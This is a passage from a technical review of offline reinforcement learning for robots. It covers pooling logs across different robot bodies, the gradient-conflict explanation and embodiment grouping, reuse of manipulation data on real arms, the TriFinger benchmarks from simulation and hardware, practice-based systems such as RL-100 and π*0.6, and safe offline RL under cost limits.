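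The task was to walk at 1 m/s, forwards in half of the datasets and backwards in the rest. Abe and colleagues first trained a separate controller for each robot by trial and error in the simulator and recorded its experience. From these recordings they built three types of dataset, each with a million time steps per robot. The expert datasets contain only the finished controller's experience. The expert replay datasets cover its training evenly, from the first attempts until it reached about 90% of its final performance. The 70% suboptimal datasets combine 700,000 time steps from early in training with 300,000 from late in training.

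### One network for different bodies

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it cannot control both a robot with 12 joints and one with 19. Abe and colleagues used the URMA architecture from *One Policy to Run Them All* (2024), which processes joints one at a time. For each joint, URMA takes current readings, such as position and speed, and a description of fixed properties, such as rotation axis and torque limit. One small network encodes the readings, and another uses the description to weight them. Summing the results over all joints gives a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the number of joints. URMA processes the feet the same way, then adds readings for the whole body, such as the speed of the trunk, to the list.

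The policy also produces commands joint by joint. A shared network turns the list into a general code for the action, and an output network combines this code with each joint's description to produce that joint's command, so a robot with 12 joints gets 12 commands. Abe and colleagues also needed a critic, which must take an action as input, so they padded the shorter command lists with zeros to match the longest.

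The policy receives properties of the robot's body, not its name, so it can control a robot that was absent from training. *One Policy to Run Them All* demonstrated this on hardware with a policy trained online in simulation. The policy made three real quadrupeds walk without further training, including one it had never controlled in simulation.

### What pooling gained

On expert logs of forward walking, the pooled policy scored about the same with IQL, which uses rewards, as with behaviour cloning, which does not (63.39 and 63.31, measured as total reward per episode averaged over robots). IQL did better on three of the four mixed-quality datasets. On expert replay logs, it led by 54.61 to 49.71 forwards and by 51.86 to 42.87 backwards. On the 70% suboptimal logs, it led forwards (36.62 to 30.52) but trailed backwards (38.69 to 41.42).

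Pre-training on pooled data also sped up learning on new robots. Abe and colleagues pre-trained a network on data from all the robots but one, fine-tuned it on the remaining robot's log, and compared it with a network that started from scratch. They show learning curves for the four-legged Silver Badger and the two-legged Unitree G1 and Cassie, and the pre-trained network learned faster on all three. Because the fine-tuning was also offline, the faster learning saved computing time. It would save time collecting data on the robot only if a pre-trained policy also needed a smaller log, and the experiment did not vary the log's size.

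### Large gains and large losses on poor data

With expert logs, every robot scored within 1.5 points of its result when trained alone. With the 70% suboptimal logs, some robots improved greatly and others lost the ability to walk. The table shows forward-walking scores for IQL and TD3+BC. The cosine column measures how closely a robot's training updates under IQL align with those of the other robots.

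| Robot | Legs | IQL, alone | IQL, pooled | Average cosine | TD3+BC, alone | TD3+BC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.76 | 52.39 | 0.102 | 51.97 | 52.18 |
| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 14.46 | 40.05 | 0.118 | 52.56 | 52.57 |
| Silver Badger | 4 | 15.98 | 40.53 | 0.118 | 52.56 | 40.58 |
| Unitree A1 | 4 | 14.55 | 27.38 | 0.114 | 27.86 | 27.65 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.00 | 47.81 | 0.070 | 32.53 | 12.50 |
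| Talos | 2 | 3.26 | 10.17 | 0.088 | 73.97 | 6.14 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.47 | 6.00 | 0.097 | 33.44 | 1.42 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.93 | 0.86 | 0.088 | 66.71 | 1.94 |
| Mean of all 16 | | 39.42 | 37.57 | 0.097 | 49.73 | 35.55 |

H1 and G1 are clear cases of negative transfer. IQL learned to walk at expert level from each robot's own logs, but adding the other fifteen robots' logs destroyed that performance. Abe and colleagues suggest that two-legged robots do worse because the dataset contains few bodies like theirs. But two small humanoids, the Robotis OP3 and the NAO, lost only about five points each.

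Pooling data across robots helped less than the IQL results suggest. It raised Go2's score with IQL from 13.76 to 52.39, but TD3+BC reached 51.97 from Go2's log alone. Go2's log therefore already contained enough information to reach about the same score, and pooling compensated for IQL's weakness on that log. With TD3+BC, no robot gained more than ten points from pooling, and six lost more than ten.

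The losses also depend on details of training. *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fakhari Zavareh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pooled IQL training on the same 70% suboptimal logs. H1 scored 26.8 and G1 scored 45.8, well below what they achieve when trained alone but far from collapse. Some settings differed from those of Abe and colleagues. For instance, the size of each update was capped at 5.0 rather than 0.5.

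### Conflicting gradients

Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to gradient conflict. A gradient, as used here, is the direction in which small changes to the network's weights most improve the policy on one robot's data. Pooled training averages the gradients of all robots and moves the weights along the average. The agreement between two gradients g₁ and g₂ is the cosine of the angle between them:

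C = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

C is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Below 0, they conflict.

In a network with only two weights, the gradient might be (4, 0) for a quadruped and (−1, 1) for a biped. The gradients' dot product is −4 and their lengths are 4 and 1.41, so C = −0.71. The average gradient is (1.5, 0.5). A small step along it changes each robot's objective in proportion to the dot product of that robot's gradient and the average. This is 4 × 1.5 = 6 for the quadruped, which improves, and −1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −1 for the biped, which gets worse even though its data contributed half of the average.

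Consistent with this account, the share of robot pairs with a negative cosine grew as the proportion of suboptimal data rose from zero to 30% and then to 70%. It also grew as the pool expanded from three similar Unitree quadrupeds to all nine quadrupeds and then to all sixteen robots. Abe and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.815 between a robot's average cosine with the others and its gain or loss from pooling, and conclude that conflict underlies the negative transfer.

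That correlation is based on only the six robots whose score changed by more than ten points. Four are quadrupeds that gained and two are bipeds that lost, so any property that separates these two groups would correlate with the outcome. Across all sixteen robots in the same table, the correlation is only about 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few robots. ANYmal B has the lowest average cosine, 0.070, and lost 0.19 points. H1 lost 48 points with a cosine of 0.097, the average for the whole set.

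There is reason to leave out Cassie and the hexapod, whose scores changed little, because they scored below 2 even when trained alone and could hardly drop further. This doesn't apply to ANYmal B, which scored 48.00 alone. The average cosine may also be a poor measure of severe conflict, because averaging over fifteen partners and a whole training run could hide short periods of it.

The cosine also ignores the length of the gradients, which can determine whether an averaged update harms a robot. If the quadruped's gradient in the example shrinks from (4, 0) to (1, 0), C stays at −0.71, but the average is now (0, 0.5), and a step along it improves the biped's objective. The comparison between algorithms also casts doubt on the cosine as a measure of harm. Gradients agreed better under TD3+BC (0.171 on average) than under IQL (0.097), yet pooling did far more harm under TD3+BC. However, the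 two algorithms have different training losses, so their cosines are not strictly comparable.

A more direct test is to remove the conflict and see whether the losses disappear. PCGrad (2020) does this by subtracting from each gradient the part that opposes the other gradient. In the first example, the quadruped's (4, 0) becomes (2, 2) and the biped's (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1). Their average, (1, 1.5), improves both robots. On the two 70% suboptimal datasets, PCGrad raised IQL's score by 7% on average. Grouping robots by body raised it by 34%, so either PCGrad removes conflict badly in this setting or conflict accounts for only part of the problem.

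Work outside robotics had already questioned the link between gradient conflict and negative transfer. *ForkMerge* (2023) found that the two were "not strongly correlated", and that negative transfer could even be worse when gradients agreed closely. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) likewise found that the presence of conflicts did not track performance well.

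### Grouping robots by body

The remedy, embodiment grouping, keeps one shared policy but stops averaging the gradients of very different robots. It has four steps:

1. Represent each robot as a graph, with a node for the torso, each joint and each foot, and a line between parts that connect. The joints and feet carry descriptions of their physical and control properties.
2. Compute a distance between every two robots, using a form of optimal transport between their parts called the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Half of the matching cost is for differences between matched parts, and half is for differences in how many links separate the parts within each body.
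3. Merge the closest robots into clusters until a chosen number of groups remains, four in the main comparison. The groups then stay fixed.
4. In each round of training, update the critic once with data from all the robots, then update the policy once per group, using only that group's data.

Computing the distances between all sixteen robots takes about 0.8 seconds. Abe and colleagues justify their choice of distance by showing that robots with similar bodies have more similar gradients, with a correlation of 0.63 over all pairs. But they measured those gradients on expert logs, where pooling the robots' data did no harm.

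On the 70% suboptimal logs for forward walking, grouping raised IQL's mean score from 37.57 to 51.98. Grouping also makes four policy updates per round, while plain pooling makes one, so Abe and colleagues tested plain pooling with four times as many updates, each using a quarter of the data. Its score rose to 44.20. More frequent updates therefore accounted for 6.63 points of the 14.41-point gain, leaving 7.78 for grouping.

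The choice of groups strongly affected the score. Random groups scored 38.73, while an intuitive division into quadrupeds, bipeds, hexapods and bipeds without a torso scored 34.45, worse than no grouping. Abe and colleagues suggest that leg count misses properties that shape the gradients, such as limb length and motor placement. Another possible reason is that the intuitive division gives the only hexapod its own group, so a quarter of the policy updates came from a robot that never learned to walk from this data.

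Fakhari Zavareh and colleagues tried to improve on fixed groups by recomputing the groups every 5,000 training steps from a mixture of body similarity and current gradient similarity. Their method also lets every robot contribute to every group's update, with more weight where it fits better. In their runs, plain pooling scored 41.89, fixed groups 48.28 and the new method 52.79. The new method's gain over fixed groups is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs with fixed groups, which was 5.88. On expert and replay logs, the new method scored slightly below fixed groups.

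One variant bears on why grouping works. It computes the group gradients as usual, then averages them and applies that same average at all four updates, so the policy never takes a separate step for any group. If grouping helped by keeping conflicting robots apart, this change should have removed the benefit. The variant scored 49.79, slightly above fixed groups and about three points below the full method.

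This variant weights each group equally, so robots in small groups count for more than they would in a plain average over robots. If the four groups contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 robots, with no robot in more than one group, the robot on its own supplies a quarter of the combined update, compared with a sixteenth under plain pooling, while each robot in the largest group supplies one twenty-eighth. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving unusual robots more weight and from updating more often. Plain pooling with four updates per round and extra weight for unusual robots would be a useful control, but neither paper reports one.

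### Return without a count of falls

All of these scores are returns, and neither paper reports falls, collisions or damage. The reward formula helps interpret the scores. For every robot, following the commanded speed has twice the weight of following the commanded turn, and the speed term is exp(−error²/0.25). The commanded turn is zero here, so a robot that stands still when it should walk at 1 m/s gets all of the reward for turning and exp(−4), or about 2%, of the reward for speed. Its total is 35% of the maximum before penalties.

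When trained alone with IQL, A1, Go1, Go2 and Badger each earned between 26% and 30% of their expert scores, which would fit robots that mostly stood still. After pooling, H1 earned 11% of its expert score and G1 about 1%. Those scores are too low for a robot that stands still through the episode, so these two probably fell early or moved violently. If so, pooling got some of the standing robots to walk but made some robots that could already walk fall. A falling humanoid is far more dangerous to a person nearby than a quadruped that doesn't move, but average return reflects only the reward lost in each case.

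The return also undercounts repeated collisions, because each one subtracts 1 but the total reward for a step cannot go below zero. On H1, perfect tracking earns 3 per step, so three collisions in a step cancel it and a fourth has no effect. The logs store only this total, so cost labels would again have to come from the recorded states, although end-of-episode markers might serve as rough labels for falls.

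Averaging over training runs also hides failures. In the results of Fakhari Zavareh and colleagues, A1's average over five runs is close to 14, 22, 30, 38 or 45 under nearly every method. These values are about 8 apart, as they would be if each run ended near either 14 or 53. A1's middling averages would then combine runs that failed completely with runs that fully succeeded, and the same method on the same data could produce either.

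### More bodies, and real machines

H1's collapse does not mean its body is unsuited to a shared policy. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used a version of URMA to train one policy for about a thousand bodies. A survey, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), reports that such policies generalised better as the number of training bodies grew, and that they transferred to a real Go2 and a real H1, neither of which was in the training set. A thousand systematically varied bodies differ less from their nearest matches than sixteen commercial robots do. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) used 50 basic designs and ten million variations.

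The closest hardware evidence on pooling logs comes from manipulation policies trained by behaviour cloning. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) further trained a large network on recorded demonstrations from two humanoid upper bodies and a single arm. The network had been pre-trained to turn camera images and written instructions into commands. They ran twelve tasks with twenty trials each. Policies trained separately for each robot succeeded in 60.8% of trials. One policy trained on data from all three robots and two simulated benchmarks succeeded in 50.0%, and did worse on every task.

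Zhang and colleagues limited the loss by weighting individual samples. A scoring network takes a recorded action and predicts which image in a set followed it. If the true image is easy to identify, the action had a clear effect, and the sample gets up to four times its normal weight. The weight of an unclear sample can drop to a quarter of normal. With this weighting, separate policies succeeded in 67.1% of trials and the pooled policy in 63.8%. These success rates do not distinguish harmless failures from ones that break something.

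Pooling can also help real robots considerably. In *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a wheeled humanoid that had received new cameras and grippers, and combined demonstrations from before and after the upgrade. The hardest task was inserting a flower into a narrow vase. With 4.3 hours of new data, the robot succeeded in 10.0% of 60 trials, and adding 17 hours of old data did not change that rate. With a separate batch of 15.6 hours of new data, the success rate was 23.3% without the old data and 86.7% with it. Old data helped less when the robot inserted a pen, raising an already high success rate from 85.0% to 93.3%.

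Wang and colleagues conclude that old data starts to help once the robot has reached a minimum level of competence from new data, and they attribute this to better agreement between gradients. However, the larger batch was also cleaner and its operators were trained more strictly, so competence was not the only thing that changed. Competence also does not protect a robot from negative transfer when the bodies differ more. H1 and G1 both walked at expert level when trained on their own logs, but negative transfer still occurred after pooling.

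## Recorded manipulation data reused for new tasks on real arms

If the robot stays the same and only its task changes, the recorded data still reflects the robot's physics and the old commands still work, so engineers only need to recompute the rewards. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works on a real arm. The study, called Real-ORL, took more than 800 robot hours and 270 hours of human work. It covers over 6,500 trajectories, or recorded attempts at a task, with about 3,000 used for training and the rest for testing the learned policies.

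The robot was a table-mounted Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the simplest task, reaching, the arm moved from one pose to another. In the other three, it had to slide a heavy glass lid across the table, lift it by 10 centimetres, or pick it up and place it on a chopping board. Cameras tracked tags on the lid, so the policies took positions as input rather than images.

Zhou and colleagues used training data from hand-written scripts that moved the arm in small steps from one sub-goal to the next and usually succeeded. They chose this data because the random or half-trained policies often used to generate logs for simulated benchmarks are unsafe on a real arm and wear out the hardware.

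Zhou and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with IQL and two other offline RL algorithms, AWAC and MOReL. AWAC uses weighted cloning like IQL, but its critic also evaluates unrecorded actions during training. MOReL, like MOPO, trains a policy inside a learned dynamics model, and they added a cloning term to keep that policy near the data. The score for an attempt is the highest reward reached during it, not a success rate. The maximum is 1, or 1.15 for pick-and-place.

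When each policy was trained on data from its own task, IQL beat behavior cloning at sliding (0.767 to 0.681) and lifting (0.880 to 0.823). Cloning beat the best offline RL method at pick-and-place (0.818 to 0.750), and all methods did about equally well at reaching.

### Absolute and relative commands

These scores use the best command format for each method. An absolute command gives a joint's target angle, while a relative command gives a change from its current angle. Cloning did best with absolute commands on three of the four tasks, and the offline RL methods did better with relative ones.

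Zhou and colleagues suggest that relative commands keep a policy's actions close to the arm's current position. This helps algorithms that search among possible actions more than it helps cloning. Relative commands may also help by limiting the effect of extrapolation error. Suppose a joint is at 0.2 radians and the critic overrates a target of 1.5. With absolute commands, one wrong output moves the joint 1.3 radians. With relative commands capped at 0.05 radians per step, the joint moves only that far before the policy observes the new state and chooses again.

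The command format also mattered for safety. Some policies crashed the arm violently, and Zhou and colleagues marked their scores as below zero. Six of the 24 combinations of offline RL algorithm, task and state description that used absolute commands led to such crashes. None of the 24 that used relative commands did, nor did any of the cloned policies. All six crashing policies had learned from logs of safe operation.

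### Borrowing data from other tasks

In the transfer tests, policies trained on logs from several tasks, with the rewards recomputed for the task at hand.

| Method | Training data | Slide | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | the task's own log | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| Behaviour cloning | slide + lift | 0.595 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| Behaviour cloning | all three | 0.610 | 0.609 | 0.640 |
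| MOReL | the task's own log | 0.629 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| MOReL | slide + lift | 0.616 | 0.726 | 0.636 |
| MOReL | all three | 0.715 | 0.896 | 0.753 |
| AWAC | the task's own log | 0.732 | 0.863 | 0.735 |
| AWAC | slide + lift | 0.734 | 0.899 | 0.813 |
| AWAC | all three | 0.644 | 0.728 | 0.758 |
| IQL | the task's own log | 0.767 | 0.880 | 0.601 |
| IQL | slide + lift | 0.704 | 0.863 | 0.842 |
| IQL | all three | 0.643 | 0.684 | 0.833 |

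Behavior cloning got worse whenever the log included other tasks, because it doesn't use rewards to pick out the movements that suit the current task. MOReL gained most from the full collection, probably because any real movement helps it learn the arm's dynamics. AWAC and IQL learned pick-and-place better from sliding and lifting data than from the task's own log, but their lifting scores fell sharply when pick-and-place data was added. Adding data from related tasks can therefore help or hurt, even with the same robot and lid.

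The scores probably overstate how much of each skill transferred. A cloned policy trained only on sliding scored 0.582 at lifting, although its training data included no lifting. A score near 0.6 therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy lifted the lid. IQL trained only on sliding scored 0.810 at pick-and-place. Zhou and colleagues observed that these policies grasped the lid more reliably and then collected reward for bringing it closer to the goal. Grasping clearly transferred, but the evidence that placing did is weaker. None of the scores in the table reaches the average of the scripts that produced the data (0.819, 0.948 and 0.875).

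Two further tests kept the sliding task but changed its conditions. In one, the researchers removed from the training data every run in which the lid started in the middle of the table, then tested the policies there. Cloning scored 0.764, compared with 0.791 with the full log, while IQL scored 0.811 either way. In the other test, the goal moved along a circle, a square or the outline of a digit, whereas every goal in the log was stationary. The cloned policy got stuck on the circle, the square and the figure 8, but the offline RL policies mostly traced the whole curve.

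### The same hand in simulation and in reality

Real-ORL had no simulated counterpart, so it could not show whether simulated benchmarks predict such results. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) provides matching simulated and real datasets to test this. The robot, a TriFinger, has three fingers around a small arena containing a cube. One task is to push the cube to within two centimetres of a target. The harder task is to lift it to a target position and turn it to within 22 degrees of a target orientation.

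The researchers trained expert policies in simulation and ran them both in a simulator and on six real robots. Each dataset holds 16 hours of pushing or 20 hours of lifting. The expert logs contain only the expert's runs. In the mixed logs below, half the runs come from a weaker policy with random noise added to its actions. The researchers tested each learned policy on the system its data came from. CRR (critic regularized regression) is another form of cloning that favours actions with high estimated value. The lifting results use algorithm settings tuned in simulation.

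| Task and log | System | Recorded runs | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | simulated | 95% | 83% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Push, expert | real | 92% | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% |
| Push, mixed | simulated | 53% | 53% | 88% | 83% | 66% |
| Push, mixed | real | 51% | 48% | 84% | 69% | 68% |
| Lift, expert | simulated | 87% | 80% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Lift, expert | real | 66% | 28% | 54% | 31% | 48% |
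| Lift, mixed | simulated | 50% | 47% | 69% | 54% | 64% |
| Lift, mixed | real | 40% | 9% | 29% | 12% | 15% |

The expert did worse at lifting on the real robots, but this explains only part of the drop. Cloning achieved 92% of the expert's success rate in simulation and 42% on hardware, while CRR achieved 97% in simulation and 82% on hardware. Simulated results could also be a poor guide to which algorithm to use. After training on the expert log, CQL succeeded in 3% of simulated pushes and 54% of real ones. At lifting, its success rate never exceeded 1% in simulation or on hardware.

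To test whether sensor noise was the cause, Gürtler and colleagues generated new simulated logs with up to twice the noise they had measured on the real robots. Performance fell only slowly as the noise increased. Delays in sensing and action were also an unlikely cause, because the simulator already included them. The researchers conclude that the likelier causes are the contact between soft fingertips and cube and the slight bending of fingertips and limbs, which the simulator does not model well. They reached this conclusion by elimination, without varying either factor. Differences between individual robots mattered little, since the policies did about equally well on a TriFinger that had contributed no data.

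*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition that used the same hand. Teams received real expert and mixed logs for both tasks and could use any learning method, but could not train on other data. The winners, from University College Dublin, used behaviour cloning on filtered data. They took the highest-scoring runs from the mixed log, trained a classifier to recognise similar runs, added the ones it picked out, and repeated this until the set stopped growing. They also added rotated copies of the data, because the three fingers stand symmetrically around the arena.

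Their four policies averaged a return of about 785, compared with 751 for the recorded runs, 714 for CRR and 516 for plain cloning. On the mixed lifting log they succeeded in 46% of attempts, against 29% for CRR and 9% for plain cloning. CRR did better on the expert lifting log, with 54% to their 48%. These results count only partly against offline RL, because the filter starts from rewards and in effect gives each run a weight of 0 or 1. Cleaning the data mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm, at least where half the log came from a capable expert.

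The teams also sent 1,660 jobs to the robots to test their policies. The TriFinger is suited to this because it has limits on torque and joint position, a barrier around the arena and a closed housing. Engineers could not choose between policies by testing them so freely on an arm that works next to people.

### What safe data leave out

The TriFinger's protection also allowed its designers to record clumsy behaviour. Logs from most robots will look more like Real-ORL's, with competent and careful runs. Such runs help protect the robot from damage, but they give the learner few examples of what to avoid.

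This weakens offline RL methods such as IQL. In the earlier example, where the actions were worth 0 and 1, IQL's weighted cloning gave the better action twenty times the weight of the worse one. If every run in the log succeeds, the values might instead be 0.95 and 1. With β = 3, the better action then gets only exp(3 × 0.05), or about 1.16, times the weight of the worse one, so the result is close to plain cloning.

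Training a cost critic is even harder when the log contains no violations, because every recorded cost is 0 and a critic that outputs 0 for every action fits the data perfectly. Pessimism does not solve this, because it penalises an unrecorded harmless detour as heavily as an unrecorded collision.

Poor data can help in principle. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline RL on sufficiently noisy data can outperform cloning on expert data, especially when tasks are long. The TriFinger results are mixed. When Gürtler and colleagues added weak runs to a fixed set of real expert runs, CRR's success rate rose from 78% to 84% at pushing but fell from 37% to 29% at lifting. Failures are useful only if the algorithm can identify which actions caused them, and lifting is a long sequence in which one slip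 usually makes the whole attempt fail.

Zhou and colleagues propose using logs from other tasks as a safe substitute for bad data. They widen coverage, but logs of careful sliding or lifting contain few dropped lids. Other researchers deliberately collect failures to train safety critics.

### Scenes that the log does not contain

Real-ORL's tests kept the same table and lid. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested policies in entirely new scenes. They used 16 simple video games with program-generated levels that vary in layout and appearance. They trained policies on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, then tested them on unseen levels. Cloning beat BCQ, CQL and IQL on both the new levels and the training levels.

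Cloning won even when half of the data came from a player half as good as the expert, which usually favours offline RL. When trained on similar mixed data from a single level and tested on that level, the offline RL methods matched or beat cloning in most games. They lost this advantage when the data covered many levels. IQL had trouble learning even the training levels, so part of the problem was fitting varied data.

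With the log fixed at a million steps, every method scored clearly higher on new levels when those steps were spread over more levels, up to 100,000. Recording ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels raised scores only slightly. If this carries over to robots, ten runs with each of a hundred objects would improve performance on new objects more than a thousand runs with one object.

The game results seem to contradict Real-ORL, where offline RL handled a region of the table with no data better than cloning did. But the Real-ORL policies received exact positions for a familiar lid, and the missing region lay between two well-covered ones, whereas the game policies had to interpret images of unfamiliar places. The Real-ORL result is therefore weak evidence about a robot in a new kitchen, and the game result is indirect evidence because it involved no robot.

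Mediratta and colleagues did not establish why offline RL did worse. Pessimism may be one cause, since a method that penalizes whatever the log lacks might also penalize good actions in a new scene. But theory does not support rejecting pessimism outright. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the failure of standard methods in unseen environments, and the remedies it proposes are themselves pessimistic.

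*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, July 2026) argues that the amount of pessimism matters less than its structure. Its example is a simulated two-joint arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. The same torques still work when the whole scene is rotated, so a value function should give the same values before and after a rotation. Lowering every value by 10 at every shoulder position leaves the best action unchanged, but if pessimism lowers values by different amounts at different positions, the network can learn a dependence on position that does not exist in the task and apply it to positions it has never seen.

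Weltevrede and colleagues prove two results for very wide neural networks:

- If the pessimistic values respect the task's symmetry and the best action leads by a large enough margin, the policy is optimal in new scenes with high probability, however large the pessimism.
- In some problems, a mildly pessimistic value function that breaks the symmetry fails in new scenes, while a far more pessimistic one that respects it succeeds.

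They then trained ordinary networks to reproduce pessimistic values at four shoulder positions and tested the arm at others. When the values were up to 1 too low, an error as large as the best possible return, both kinds of pessimism gave perfect performance at the training positions. At new positions, symmetric pessimism scored 0.99 and asymmetric pessimism 0.68. When the values were up to 10 too low, these scores were 0.99 and 0.23.

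Real logs are likely to produce asymmetric pessimism. If an operator mostly worked on the left side of a table, the data are scarcer on the right, and pessimism will be stronger there. The common remedy is to add rotated copies of the data. Weltevrede and colleagues got better results from a consistency loss, an extra training term that penalises the policy for giving different outputs for a scene and its rotated copy. With IQL and a log of poor runs from one shoulder position, the score at new positions was 0.32 without either remedy, 0.61 with rotated copies and 0.85 with the consistency loss.

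Using symmetry this way requires engineers to know the symmetry in advance, and real machines are only approximately symmetric. The Dublin team had to adjust their training because friction and finger dimensions may vary from one side of the TriFinger to another. Risks can also be asymmetric when the task is symmetric. If a person stands on the right of the table, a swing to the right and its mirror image may earn the same reward but carry very different risks.

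### Adding the robot's own mistakes to the log

Two systems from late 2025 reach much higher success rates by letting the robot practise between rounds of offline training. Each update uses a fixed log, but practice adds new attempts to the log between updates, including the policy's own errors. This addresses the shortage of failures in safe data, but it requires those failures to happen on a real machine.

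Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained a separate policy for each of eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and boxes, and loading a juicer. Training had three stages:

1. The policy cloned human demonstrations, 804 in total over all tasks, which took 12.5 hours to record.
2. The policy ran on the robot, and an offline RL algorithm trained on the growing log. The algorithm limits how far each update can change the policy and uses an estimate from the log to decide whether to accept the change. This stage used 3,965 runs and 45.3 hours.
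3. The policy learned online from another 3,037 runs, which took 39.5 hours.

Average success was 67.8% after cloning, 91.8% after the offline stage and 100% after the online stage. Box folding improved most, from 48% to 96% and then 100%. About 13% of the recorded hours were human demonstrations, and nearly all the rest were the robot's own practice. The 100% rate comes from 50 to 250 attempts per task and policy version. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, which would be high for a failure that injures someone.

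The trained policies also handled some changes without retraining. They succeeded in 90% of attempts at pouring water after practising with nuts, 100% at bowling on a different surface, and 80% at pushing a block among unfamiliar objects. Pouring with a new container was harder and succeeded in 60% of attempts even after one to three hours of further training.

Lei and colleagues measured success, speed and robustness to disturbance, but not safety. A supervisor could stop a run early if it looked unsafe, though they do not say how often this happened. A stopped run earned a reward of 0, the same as a run that took too long, so the algorithm could not learn from the reward alone that a dangerous movement was worse than a slow one. The researchers also trained a faster version of each policy, but for safety reasons they did not test it on removing oranges from the juicer, where the arm's pose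 can jump suddenly in a tight, slippery space.

The company Physical Intelligence started from far more recorded data. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, and a training method called RECAP. They pre-trained the network with offline RL on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and kinds of robot, then specialised it for folding laundry, making espresso or assembling boxes on a pair of arms.

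RECAP gives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. A value network learns to predict the total remaining reward, which for a successful run is minus the number of steps left. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and after 50 steps it predicts 30. The advantage of those 50 steps is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot did better than expected. If the network instead predicted 90 remaining steps at that point, the advantage would be −40.

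The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative relative to a task-specific threshold. In use, the robot always receives the positive label. Weighted cloning, as in IQL and AWAC, would largely ignore the poor actions. A weighted-cloning method trained on the same data produced policies that folded T-shirts and shorts noticeably more slowly.

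Offline pre-training helped but was not enough. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of each task, let the robot practise, and had people label each run as a success or failure. An expert could take over by remote control to correct mistakes. Box assembly needed two rounds of practice, each with 600 unaided runs and 360 runs with corrections. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the original level after the second. On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the policy that had only pre-training and demonstrations.

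Amin and colleagues evaluate their policies by successes per hour and success rate. Neither measures safety, although some dangerous events count as failures. An espresso run fails if the robot spills the coffee, drops the metal filter holder, or takes longer than 200 seconds. Most failures in box assembly were timeouts. A policy could therefore have a lower failure rate because it is faster, while still knocking things over as often as before.

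Corrections could provide a direct record of danger, because an expert often takes over when something is about to go wrong. RECAP labels the expert's actions as positive, so the policy learns how to recover. But if the rescued run succeeds, its reward reflects only the time lost. A near-accident that adds 40 steps gets the same penalty as 40 steps of harmless hesitation, and the value network has no separate safety signal to distinguish them.

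## A policy used under a different safety limit

Engineers may tighten or relax a safety limit after training, for instance when a robot that used to work in an empty warehouse starts working near visitors. The robot, its physics, its task and the recorded data stay the same. The log must include a cost for each step, which the manipulation logs did not.

A policy trained for one safety limit works poorly under others. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) trained separate policies for limits of 5, 20 and 40 on the same logs. In one simulated task, a ball-shaped robot earns reward for moving quickly between two boundaries and incurs costs for unsafe speeds or positions. The policy trained for a limit of 40 had an average cost of about 28, nearly six times a limit of 5. The policy trained for a limit of 5 had an average cost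 of almost 0, so it would be safe under either limit, but it earned less than half as much reward (0.25 against 0.53).

A new kind of hazard is harder to handle because it changes the cost function itself. If the serving robot's log has cost labels only for touching a diner, a cost critic trained on it learns nothing about spilled soup, and no setting of the limit will prevent spills. Engineers have to add cost labels for spills to the old log, if its recorded states show them, and retrain. For example, *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a cost for motor effort to existing D4RL logs, which had no costs. *CORMA* (2026) handles several costs at once, but each still needs labels in the data.

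### Building the limit into training

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that keeping a policy close to the log conflicts with enforcing a safety limit if the log contains unsafe runs, because the policy copies their unsafe actions. This conflict affects the obvious approach, which is to train a cost critic, keep the policy close to the log, and enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. Deleting the unsafe runs removes the conflict but also discards their useful parts, which often earned high rewards.

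Their method, CPQ, treats unseen actions as unsafe. A generative network trained on the log flags actions unlike the recorded ones, and training pushes the estimated cost of flagged actions above the limit, towards 1.5 times its value. The reward critic then learns from the target

r + γ × (Q_r(s′, a′) if Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ limit, otherwise 0)

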